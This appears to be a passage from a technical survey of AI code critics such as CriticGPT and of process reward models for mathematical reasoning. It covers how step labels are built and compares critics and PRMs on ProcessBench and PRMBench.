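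One of the sample critiques shows why filtering can be hard. A participant in an earlier study had written two Python functions, one to encrypt a string and one to decrypt it. CriticGPT made two specific complaints:

- The code imports the encryption library under the name `Crypto`, when the library's preferred name is `Cryptodome`. This risks a clash with an outdated, insecure library.
- The code throws away the authentication tag, so nobody can check whether the message has been altered.

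The researchers note that at least one of the comments describes a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The second comment is correct, because the encryption mode this code uses produces a short tag for detecting changes to the message, and the code discards it. The first is probably the hallucination. The library, pycryptodome, installs under the name `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` is the name used by a sister package, pycryptodomex. But the outdated library does exist and also uses the name `Crypto`, so the comment is partly true. A reviewer would need to know how these packages are named, or look it up, before deleting the comment.

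Nitpicks also waste time. The researchers use another sample program to show that CriticGPT sometimes exaggerates minor issues. The program is supposed to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`, and it checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT correctly points out that files in a folder such as `/safedir2` would also pass the check. It then criticizes the program for opening files only for reading, although the task never asked for anything else, and warns that this could create vulnerabilities.

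Both test sets contain only programs with known bugs, so they cannot measure how often CriticGPT raises a false alarm on a correct program. With FSBS it would always highlight something, even in a correct program, because the search forces a highlight in the first round. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) later made half of its training programs correct so that the model would not learn to call everything buggy. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) judge that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes OpenAI's later code reviewer.

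### ChatGPT as a reviewer of ChatGPT's code

Prompting ChatGPT to review code that ChatGPT wrote is close to self-critique, and CriticGPT shows what the same starting model can do after being trained to critique.

ChatGPT's review of this code only approximates self-critique. A person wrote each inserted bug, so ChatGPT is not looking for its own mistakes. Some of these bugs also passed the contractors' check because ChatGPT missed them, which may make the set unusually hard for it. The human-detected bugs are a better match because ChatGPT made them, although the version that wrote the code may not have been the version that reviewed it. That set is also biased because it leaves out every error the original rater overlooked.

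On human-detected bugs, CriticGPT beat ChatGPT in 62.7% of comparisons, but it also benefited from a search over 28 critiques. Separating the effects of training and search requires results from the other versions that McAleese and colleagues tested.

| Critic | Training after the shared checkpoint | Search | Result on human-detected bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Full ChatGPT training | None | Baseline |
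| ChatGPT with search | Full ChatGPT training | FSBS, using the critique reward model | More comprehensive than ChatGPT, but still many spurious claims |
| ChatGPT, less compute | Shorter training on part of the ChatGPT data | None | Less comprehensive than RL-only CriticGPT, with more spurious claims |
| CriticGPT, RL only | Critique training, with less compute than ChatGPT | None | Fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT, but can be less comprehensive |
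| CriticGPT | Critique training, with less compute than ChatGPT | FSBS | More comprehensive than ChatGPT, with fewer spurious claims |

Compared with the full version of ChatGPT, RL-only CriticGPT made fewer false or trivial claims, but it could also leave out more serious problems. The researchers suggest that this was because training had made the critic more conservative and because the model had received less training compute than ChatGPT.

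The fairest comparison is with the version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training. The researchers chose the checkpoint of that version that best caught inserted bugs in a validation set, but RL-only CriticGPT was still more comprehensive and made fewer spurious claims on human-detected bugs. Neither used the search, and both started from the same underlying model, so the difference most likely comes from the training data. This is good evidence that prompted ChatGPT critiqued less well than its underlying model could learn to, and it is consistent with the view that self-critique suffers from a lack of training in critique.

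This does not rule out other explanations for CriticGPT's advantage. Some of the benefit may come from learning what kinds of bug to expect, which is knowledge more than skill. RL-only CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and the researchers found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. ChatGPT may also be lenient toward code that resembles its own. If so, training on thousands of examples of faulty ChatGPT code could remove that leniency and produce the same scores.

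The critics also failed on natural errors in ChatGPT's solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, the researchers sampled ChatGPT until they had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices, even on the hardest problems, where people needed the most help.

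McAleese and colleagues suspect a mismatch in effort, because each correct solution took many samples to find and the critic had one attempt at finding the bug. Missing knowledge could also explain it. If ChatGPT can rarely solve a problem, a critic from the same checkpoint may not know enough to recognise a subtly wrong solution, however much it has practised writing critiques. The test used an early critic without FSBS, so it doesn't show that a better critic would have failed too.

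The evidence is also limited to short, self-contained programs. The researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines, for which it can be hard even to say where the error is.

### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

A critic can fail to detect a flaw, or detect it but fail to put it into words. Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to measure the second kind of failure two years before CriticGPT. CriticGPT's developers studied the same question and got a result that suggests the opposite.

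Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries of what a passage says about a given topic. They trained a single model to write, judge and criticise these summaries by imitating people. Because the same weights did all three tasks, the model could in principle draw on anything it could use to judge a summary when criticising one.

A percentage of correct verdicts and a percentage of good critiques are not directly comparable, so the researchers turned both into ways of choosing between two answers to the same question:

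- For verdicts, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to have a flaw.
- For critiques, the model criticised each answer, people judged how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one.

They then compared each chosen answer with a random pick from the same pair. Choosing at random would win 50% of these comparisons. Choosing perfectly would win 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as a tie. If verdicts lead to better choices than critiques do, the model can apparently detect flaws that it does not explain.

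Verdicts did better than critiques on summaries and on a logic task in which the model assigns true or false to variables in a formula. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this is because critiques, unlike verdicts, got outside help. Something other than the model checked whether each criticism was valid, so the model could raise a doubtful objection without being penalized if it was wrong.

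OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) attributes the gap on summaries to knowledge that models don't express, but Saunders and colleagues themselves raise a less interesting possibility. The model might recognise a particular person's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. It would then give a correct verdict without having noticed any specific flaw, so it would have none to explain.

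The critiques were useful despite the gap. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault. In another experiment, people wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they could see eight model-written critiques. The share of their criticisms that were valid was about the same, at 71% with critiques and 73% without.

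McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in code. They trained classifiers to judge whether a program had been tampered with, using pairs of good and bad programs and a large amount of extra data. Small classifiers struggled, and accuracy improved steadily with size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

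The critics caught the bugs in 54% of these programs, which suggests that writing a critique can uncover a bug as well as describe one. If critiques only reported what a classifier could already detect, the critics should have failed on nearly all of them. Saunders and colleagues had suggested that putting a criticism into words may help a model to judge, just as working through a problem in writing does. These programs were probably harder than usual for the critics too, since 54% is below the range of their catch rates on inserted bugs overall. Critics and classifiers therefore seem to miss some of the same bugs, but by no means all.

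The comparison favors the critics over the classifier. A critic could make several comments and get credit if any of them described the inserted bug, and the grader already knew what the bug was. The classifier had to give one probability for the whole program. A critique that lists the real bug beside two imaginary ones counts as a catch, but a user who didn't know the answer would have to work out which comment to believe. McAleese and colleagues concluded only that training a classifier is not enough to find out what a model knows, and left the gap between verdicts and critiques to future research.

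## How process reward models score each step

Researchers usually build a PRM by changing the last layer of a language model, since a PRM doesn't have to write comments as CriticGPT does. The last layer normally turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced it with two small layers that output a single value, and read that value only at the last token of each step. They trained the model on solutions with each step labeled 1 for correct or 0 for wrong.

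The usual training objective is cross-entropy. If the PRM gives a step probability p of being correct and the label is y, the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is labelled correct and 2.30 if it is labelled wrong, so training penalises confident mistakes most.

Some PRMs keep the ordinary output layer. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict the label as if it were the next token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Math-Shepherd* with two special tokens, and the score is the probability of the favourable one. In both designs the model processes text from left to right, so a step's score depends only on the problem and the solution up to that point. The score for step 2 of the cosine attempt, for example, can't depend on the final answer.

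### From scores to a position

The cut-off can change which step a PRM marks as the first error. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of a solution, numbered from zero, as 0.97, 0.90, 0.64, 0.35 and 0.55.

| Cut-off | Steps below it | First-error index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | −1 (no error) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |

If the real error is in step 2, this PRM fails to locate it at the usual cut-off of 0.5 but locates it at 0.7, with the same scores. A published F1 therefore depends on the cut-off as well as the PRM. For two PRMs from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on grade-school problems and also used it on the harder sets, for which it may have been unsuitable. The larger PRM passed 82.9% of correct grade-school solutions but only 31.9% of correct solutions to one set of Olympiad problems.

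*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) does not use a cut-off. It calculates the probability that each step is the first error by multiplying the probability that the step is wrong by the probabilities that all earlier steps are correct. In the example, step 3 gets 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.64 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.36, and step 2 gets 0.97 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.31. Step 3 is the most likely position, but only slightly ahead of step 2, and reporting the index alone would leave out how close they are.

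This calculation makes sense only if a score of 0.64 means a 64% chance that the step is correct. Whether it does depends largely on where the training labels came from.

### Labels from people

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition problems. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers had three options:

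- **Neutral:** the step is reasonable, correct and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify.
- **Positive:** the step meets all those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Under these rules, a true statement can be labeled negative if it is unreasonable or hard to verify. When Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on this data, they counted neutral steps as correct.

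Labellers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them resolve their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. For about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

Most of the labelled solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from an earlier PRM. In each of ten rounds, the researchers generated many solutions, selected the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest, sent them to the labellers and retrained the PRM. A high score on such a solution means that the PRM misjudged at least one step. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labellers, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions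 at random.

To join the project, labellers had to agree with Lightman and colleagues on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept testing them afterwards and removed those whose work got worse. The 75% minimum is therefore weak evidence of the actual error rate, though Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from it that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

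### Labels from how solutions turn out

Human labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues avoided them by defining a good step as one from which it is possible to reach the right answer, which a computer can test:

1. Cut the solution off after the step.
2. Have a language model, the completer, write several continuations.
3. Compare their final answers with the known right answer.

Monte Carlo labels are based on randomly sampled continuations from each step. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. A soft label is the fraction that reach it. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, using eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter model.

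The cosine attempt shows how a wrong step can get a good label. Step 2 claims that cos 208° = cos(−28°), which is false because cos 208° is negative and cos(−28°) is positive. Suppose that seven of the eight continuations answer 28, but one corrects the error and reaches the right answer, 152. Step 2 then gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125.

A correct step can also get a wrong label. Step 1, cos 568° = cos 208°, is true. But if a weaker completer has learned the same false identity as the model that wrote the solution, all eight of its continuations from step 1 might end at 28, giving the step a label of 0. Step 0, also true, would probably get a 0 for the same reason, and the labels would then put the first error two steps too early. A stronger completer would give both steps a 1.

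Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely one particular model is to finish the problem correctly from a given point. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting future success is the function of a value model, whereas a PRM should evaluate whether the current step is correct.

Sampling more continuations doesn't prevent hard labels from being wrong. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of being labeled good with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. More continuations do help correct steps on hard problems, but eight may be too few. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time.

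Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the labels matched their judgements, and fewer matched when they sampled more continuations. The labels in their dataset may be less accurate, because they come from a much smaller completer and more than half of the solutions are to harder problems.

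Even so, a PRM trained on these labels was better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing a correct answer from up to 256 candidates on competition problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this to four times as much training data and to training solutions that were more like the ones the PRM had to rank. The labels also suit the task, because the chance of reaching the right answer is a sensible basis for choosing between answers, though less so for locating an error.

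### The same model trained on four sets of labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on labels from different sources. They measured how well each resulting PRM located errors in ProcessBench and how often it chose a correct answer from eight candidates.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Errors located, hardest problems | Correct solutions passed, hardest problems | Average F1 | Accuracy choosing from eight |
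|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best of the four at finding errors, and it used the least training data. It ranked third at choosing among eight answers, but the four PRMs scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on that test. A majority vote among the answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the PRMs.

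PRM800K contains different solutions from the other datasets, so its human labels may not explain all of its advantage. The two middle rows allow a cleaner comparison because they use the same 860,000 solutions. One row uses labels from Monte Carlo sampling, and the other uses labels from a 72-billion-parameter model that judged each step directly. The judge's labels gave the better average F1. Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9, but much worse on Olympiad-level ones. This would happen if the completer could usually finish an easy problem from a correct start but often failed on a hard one, so that many correct steps got bad labels. The PRM's tendency to flag correct solutions to hard problems fits this explanation. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data passed nearly everything, so Monte Carlo labels don't always bias a PRM in the same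 direction.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. The PRM performed best when one success was enough, and it got worse as the requirement rose. Labeling correct steps as wrong therefore seems to hurt the PRM more than labeling wrong steps as correct when a continuation happens to recover from them.

When researchers develop PRMs mainly to choose answers, the scores may reflect the answer more than the reasoning. Four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

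To improve their labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the error's position. This removed about 60% of the data, but a PRM trained on the rest located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used the same filter on a larger dataset to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which reached an average F1 of 73.5. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) attributes this model's lead over the PRM trained on PRM800K to the larger training set. But the labels also came from a different source, so some of the improvement could come from the judge, which is about ten times the size of the PRM.

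### Exact labels from planning problems

In a planning puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, a program can work out the consequences of every move, so it can label steps without people or a completer. Pisano and Navigli used 11 kinds of puzzle written in a formal planning language. At each position, their program tries several random moves, labels them and turns each into an English sentence. It then makes the best move and repeats until it reaches the goal. This produced about 985,000 labelled steps from 14,714 problems.

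| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rules do not allow the move |
| 0.25 | The move makes the goal unreachable |
| 0.5 | The best route from here returns to an earlier position |
| 0.75 | The move is allowed but is not part of any best solution |
| 1 | The move is part of a best solution |

These labels have no sampling noise, but most of the scale measures how useful a move is. Only an illegal move closely resembles a false step in a proof.

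Pisano and Navigli added this planning data to existing training sets. Adding it to Math-Shepherd raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0. Adding it to PRM800K raised F1 from 60.6 to 62.9 for a Qwen model and from 46.9 to 49.3 for a Llama model. Further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the planning data made almost no difference: F1 was 73.6, against 73.5 before. Their reported average improvement of 13.4% is a relative gain over these four comparisons, and most of it comes from Math-Shepherd. For finding errors in mathematics, planning data seems to help most when the existing labels are poor.

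Planning data helped more outside mathematics. On questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, it raised the average F1 of the Qwen model trained on PRM800K from 27.6 to 33.5 and of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 28.2 to 31.8.

Pisano and Navigli also trained their PRMs to predict graded values instead of classifying steps as correct or wrong. When they trained on PRM800K without any planning data, this raised the average F1 to 60.6, from 56.5 for Zheng and colleagues' PRM. On the hardest problems, the new PRM located 49.7% of errors, up from 29.8%, but passed only 57.3% of correct solutions, down from 86.1%. Raising the cut-off would have a similar effect, so part of this change may come from the PRM flagging errors more readily rather than distinguishing good steps from bad more accurately.

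### Cheaper labels from the right answer

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, found a way to use the known right answer without sampling eight continuations for every step. They measure how much a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer, and compare this with the change for several wrong answers. For a question q, a step s and the right answer A, the label is

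[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − the average of the same difference over the wrong answers.

Suppose step 2 of the cosine attempt lowers the model's probability for 152 from 0.20 to 0.05 and raises it for 28 from 0.30 to 0.75. With 28 as the only wrong answer, the step's label is log(0.05/0.20) − log(0.75/0.30), or about −2.3. A step that changes neither probability gets 0, even if it is true.

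Lee and colleagues then rescale the labels to lie between 0 and 1, with the median at 0.5. About half the steps therefore get a label below 0.5, regardless of how many steps are wrong.

The method took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling and generated 98% fewer tokens. The resulting PRM also located errors better than one trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same 80,000 solutions, with an average F1 of 34.6 against 27.7. Both scores are low, even though the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on each test set. In a separate test, using wrong answers as well as the right one raised F1 from 15.5 to 39.5, while using only wrong answers gave 24.7.

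Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model without step labels. The training data indicates only which of two complete responses is better, and an additional training objective makes the score at every token predict the final score. The mathematical version reached an average F1 of 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method trained on the same reasoning data. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the mistake, then partly recovers as the later numbers are correct. Nikulkov acknowledges that such a score reflects the expected final outcome rather than the quality of the text so far, a limitation that Monte Carlo labels share.

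Checking final answers doesn't suit open-ended proofs, which often have no single answer to compare. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead labels the steps of proofs in ordinary language using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Training without labels or answers

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human labels or correct answers. They started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that they say had not been trained on step labels, and used the same model to produce the training signal.

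The method first inserts a plus sign after each step before a proposed error and a minus sign after the error itself. The language model's probabilities for these signs indicate how plausible that position is. The calculation is the same as in the five-step example, except that it uses probabilities from an ordinary language model instead of PRM scores.

They then put about 13 solutions one after another in a single input, so that the solutions already marked act as examples for the next. The PRM proposes an error position for each solution, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the language model rates the whole set of positions as plausible. Once trained, the PRM scores each solution separately.

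The language model could give a set of markings a high score just because it was repetitive, as when every solution had its error in the first step or none had an error. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the proposed positions fall into these two categories. They also rewarded the PRM for varied predictions, which stops it from settling on one answer too early. The training therefore relies on some human assumptions about where errors occur, but uses no information about which steps are wrong.

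They compared the PRM with the original model, which judged each solution separately by its probabilities for the plus and minus signs.

| ProcessBench problems | Original model, F1 | Unsupervised PRM, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| Competition (MATH) | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 26.6 | 39.8 |

On the last set, the PRM located 34% of errors, up from 19%, and passed 48% of correct solutions, up from 44%. Since it also passed more correct solutions, it did not locate more errors simply by reporting errors more often.

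The training data had no labels showing which steps were wrong, so the information behind this improvement must have come mostly from the original model. That model could distinguish good steps from bad better than its separate plus-or-minus judgements suggested. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain all the errors it missed.

The model was also better at locating errors than the PRM's scores indicate. Zheng and colleagues had already tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same problems by asking it to write critiques and taking a majority vote over eight attempts. Its average F1 was 52.2, compared with about 48 for the unsupervised PRM and 37 for the separate plus-or-minus judgements. The vote takes far more computation than one pass of a PRM but needs no further training. The unsupervised PRM therefore let the model's existing ability be used with less computation, and there is no sign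 that it went beyond what the original model could do by writing out its reasoning.

Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised ones, but stress that it is as good at choosing answers. It chose a correct answer from eight candidates 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the same solutions with human labels. But this test barely distinguishes PRMs that locate errors well from those that don't. The original Math-Shepherd PRM scored 60.4% on it, though its average F1 for locating errors on ProcessBench was only 31.5.

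The experiment compares models with the same base, but it doesn't measure self-critique. The solutions in ProcessBench came from 12 other models, so the results show how well Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct found other models' errors, and it could be worse at finding its own.

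## Step classifiers and prompted critics on the same test

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench in December 2024 to compare how well process reward models (PRMs) and prompted critics identify the index of the first error in the same solutions. One of the PRMs was trained from a model that was also prompted as a critic, so the results include a comparison of the two methods on the same base model.

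### The solutions and their labels

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the 3,400 solutions. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two mostly Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each set, the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Some models start a new paragraph after almost every line and others hardly ever do, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct re-divide all the solutions into more evenly sized steps.

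The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They still hesitated over problems they were unsure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth were added until three gave the same index. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions. The test therefore omits the errors that experts find hardest to place, and checkers may do worse on unfiltered solutions.

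On hard problems, a right final answer was poor evidence of a correct solution. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A checker that solved each Omni-MATH problem itself and compared only final answers would pass the faulty 51.8%.

Most errors occur early, so a checker might score well by always naming an early step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that guessing from position alone would locate about 19% of the errors in GSM8K and MATH and 22.5% in Omni-MATH. Two prompted models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, located 33% and 32% of the Omni-MATH errors, so they were using some information in the text. Two of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested located only about 14%. The comparison puts the PRMs at a disadvantage because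 they could also answer that a solution had no error, but a rate this low gives little sign that they could follow Olympiad-level reasoning.

### Scores in December 2024

| Checker | Kind | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 14.0% | 41.9% | 42.1 |
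| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

Prompted reasoning models beat every PRM in the study, so a checker could do well without training on step labels. Such training also didn't guarantee a good score, since two PRMs based on Llama 3.1 averaged 28.4 and 26.6, lower than 14 of the 19 prompted critics.

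The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels did well for its size. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct by 11 points, although that prompted model is from the same family and has ten times as many parameters. Only five critics scored higher than the PRM: the three in the table, Llama 3.3 70B (58.0) and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (61.2).

Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' advantage to being able to think before they judge a step. In its critique of the cosine attempt, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview tried several identities from memory, expressed doubt about them, and then substituted θ = 30° into the one the solution used. The two sides had opposite signs, so it identified step 2 as the error. A PRM that scores each step in a single pass cannot write out a test like this.

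The critics used different amounts of computation, however. QwQ-32B-Preview's 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight answers. With one answer per solution and greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, it averaged about 49, below the PRM trained on human labels. This may understate its ability, because greedy decoding can make a reasoning model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Unfinished answers count as wrong on both faulty and correct solutions, and QwQ's accuracy did fall on both. o1-mini is stronger evidence for prompted reasoning models, because it gave only one answer per solution and scored 31 points higher than the best PRM.

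### The same model before and after step training

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 19.9 as a prompted critic. After fine-tuning on PRM800K, it averaged 56.5.

| Problems | Errors located, prompted | Errors located, fine-tuned | Correct solutions passed, prompted | Correct solutions passed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.5% | 53.1% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 14.8% | 48.0% | 96.8% | 90.1% |
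| OlympiadBench | 7.7% | 35.7% | 91.7% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 6.9% | 29.8% | 88.0% | 86.3% |

On MATH, the fine-tuned model located more than three times as many errors, but its false-alarm rate also tripled, from 3.2% to 9.9%. Reporting errors more often could explain some of that gain. It can't explain much of the gain on Omni-MATH, where the model located four times as many errors and its false-alarm rate rose by less than two points. PRM800K's problems come from MATH, and the researchers removed any that also appeared in ProcessBench. The gains on the two Olympiad sets suggest that the model learned to check more than one kind of problem.

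The prompted score is probably a poor measure of the model's knowledge before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct specialises in solving problems and may be bad at following other instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, averaged 32.6 with the same prompt. The tasks also differed in form, because the critic had to write a review and the PRM only had to classify steps.

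*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had averaged 52.2 as a prompted critic in Zheng and colleagues' test. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each training solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The resulting PRM averaged 67.5. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did the checking instead, the PRM still averaged 65.1. The same model had also written the training solutions, so this gain came from training it on its own checks of its own work, without an answer key or a stronger teacher.

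This result is hard to explain by a simple lack of knowledge. Training could bring out knowledge the model already had, but the model had no outside source of new mathematics. Part of the improvement may come from the output format, since the PRM labels every step in turn, while the prompted critic was asked for a single index. With one check per solution instead of 16, the score was 61.8, so voting accounts for only a few points.

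Gadetsky and colleagues started from the same model and also used no correct answers, but their PRM averaged only about 48. They derived their training signal from plus-or-minus probabilities, whereas Rahman and colleagues had the model write out its checks. The written checks seem to have produced better labels than the model's immediate judgements.

*LeanPRM* made the most tightly controlled comparison. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on different data. Every version used the same prompt and reasoned before labelling the steps, so none was a one-pass classifier. Before this training, the model averaged 74.3 on ProcessBench. Training it to check PRM800K solutions raised the average to 83.0, while the same amount of training on solving mathematics problems lowered it to 71.2.

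Training this model to solve problems therefore did not make it better at checking solutions, which weakens the objection that critique training helps only by teaching mathematics. But the benefit of critique training depended on the kind of solution used. The version trained on proofs with labels from Lean scored 74.9 on ProcessBench, hardly better than with no training, though it did improve on proofs. Learning to check seems to be partly learning what counts as an error in a particular kind of work.

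### What the scores leave out

These comparisons measure how well a model checks mostly other models' solutions. Ten of the twelve models that wrote ProcessBench solutions were also tested as critics, but Zheng and colleagues did not separate a critic's results on its own solutions from its results on the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 397 of the 3,400 solutions, or about 12%, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote 254, or about 7%. If a critic were 20 points less accurate on its own 7% of the solutions than on the rest, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 points, so a large self-critique gap could exist without visibly affecting the scores. The data records which model wrote each solution, so researchers could make the split from the critics' individual answers.

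Zhao and colleagues compared critics' scores on their own reasoning about sound recordings with their scores on other models' reasoning. Most of the stronger critics scored lower on their own reasoning, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, which had the largest gaps. Two models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, scored higher on their own reasoning.

Leniency would produce this pattern, but stronger models may also make errors that any critic would struggle to find, as Pandit and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested. Comparing different critics on the same solutions would help separate the two explanations.

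The first-error index also does not measure whether a checker understood the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly named step 3 as the error in a solution about a geometric series, but misunderstood the mistake and gave a wrong value as the correction. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the critic named the right step and produced a correction that led to a valid solution. PRMs cannot take this stricter test because they do not write corrections.

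### Errors that another model inserted

PRMs and prompted critics score almost the same on *PRMBench*, a test in which most of the errors are artificial. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include particular kinds of error. The test has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels and covers nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions, confident false statements, redundant steps and circular reasoning. One small category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a checker accepts different ways of solving the same problem. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

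The main measure, PRMScore, is based on individual steps and adjusts for a checker's general tendency to approve or reject. It is not comparable with F1 on ProcessBench.

| Checker | Kind | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Prompted reasoning model | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (394 cases only) | Prompted reasoning model | 67.8 |
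| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 63.6 |

The overall scores don't show how the results differ by category. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on outright errors, which Song and colleagues group under "soundness" (73.9 against 71.4), but lower on redundant and circular steps (54.6 against 62.9). A redundant step can be true, so a PRM that learned to separate correct steps from wrong ones has no basis for rejecting it. A prompted critic can be told to look for redundancy, so some of its advantage here comes from that flexibility.

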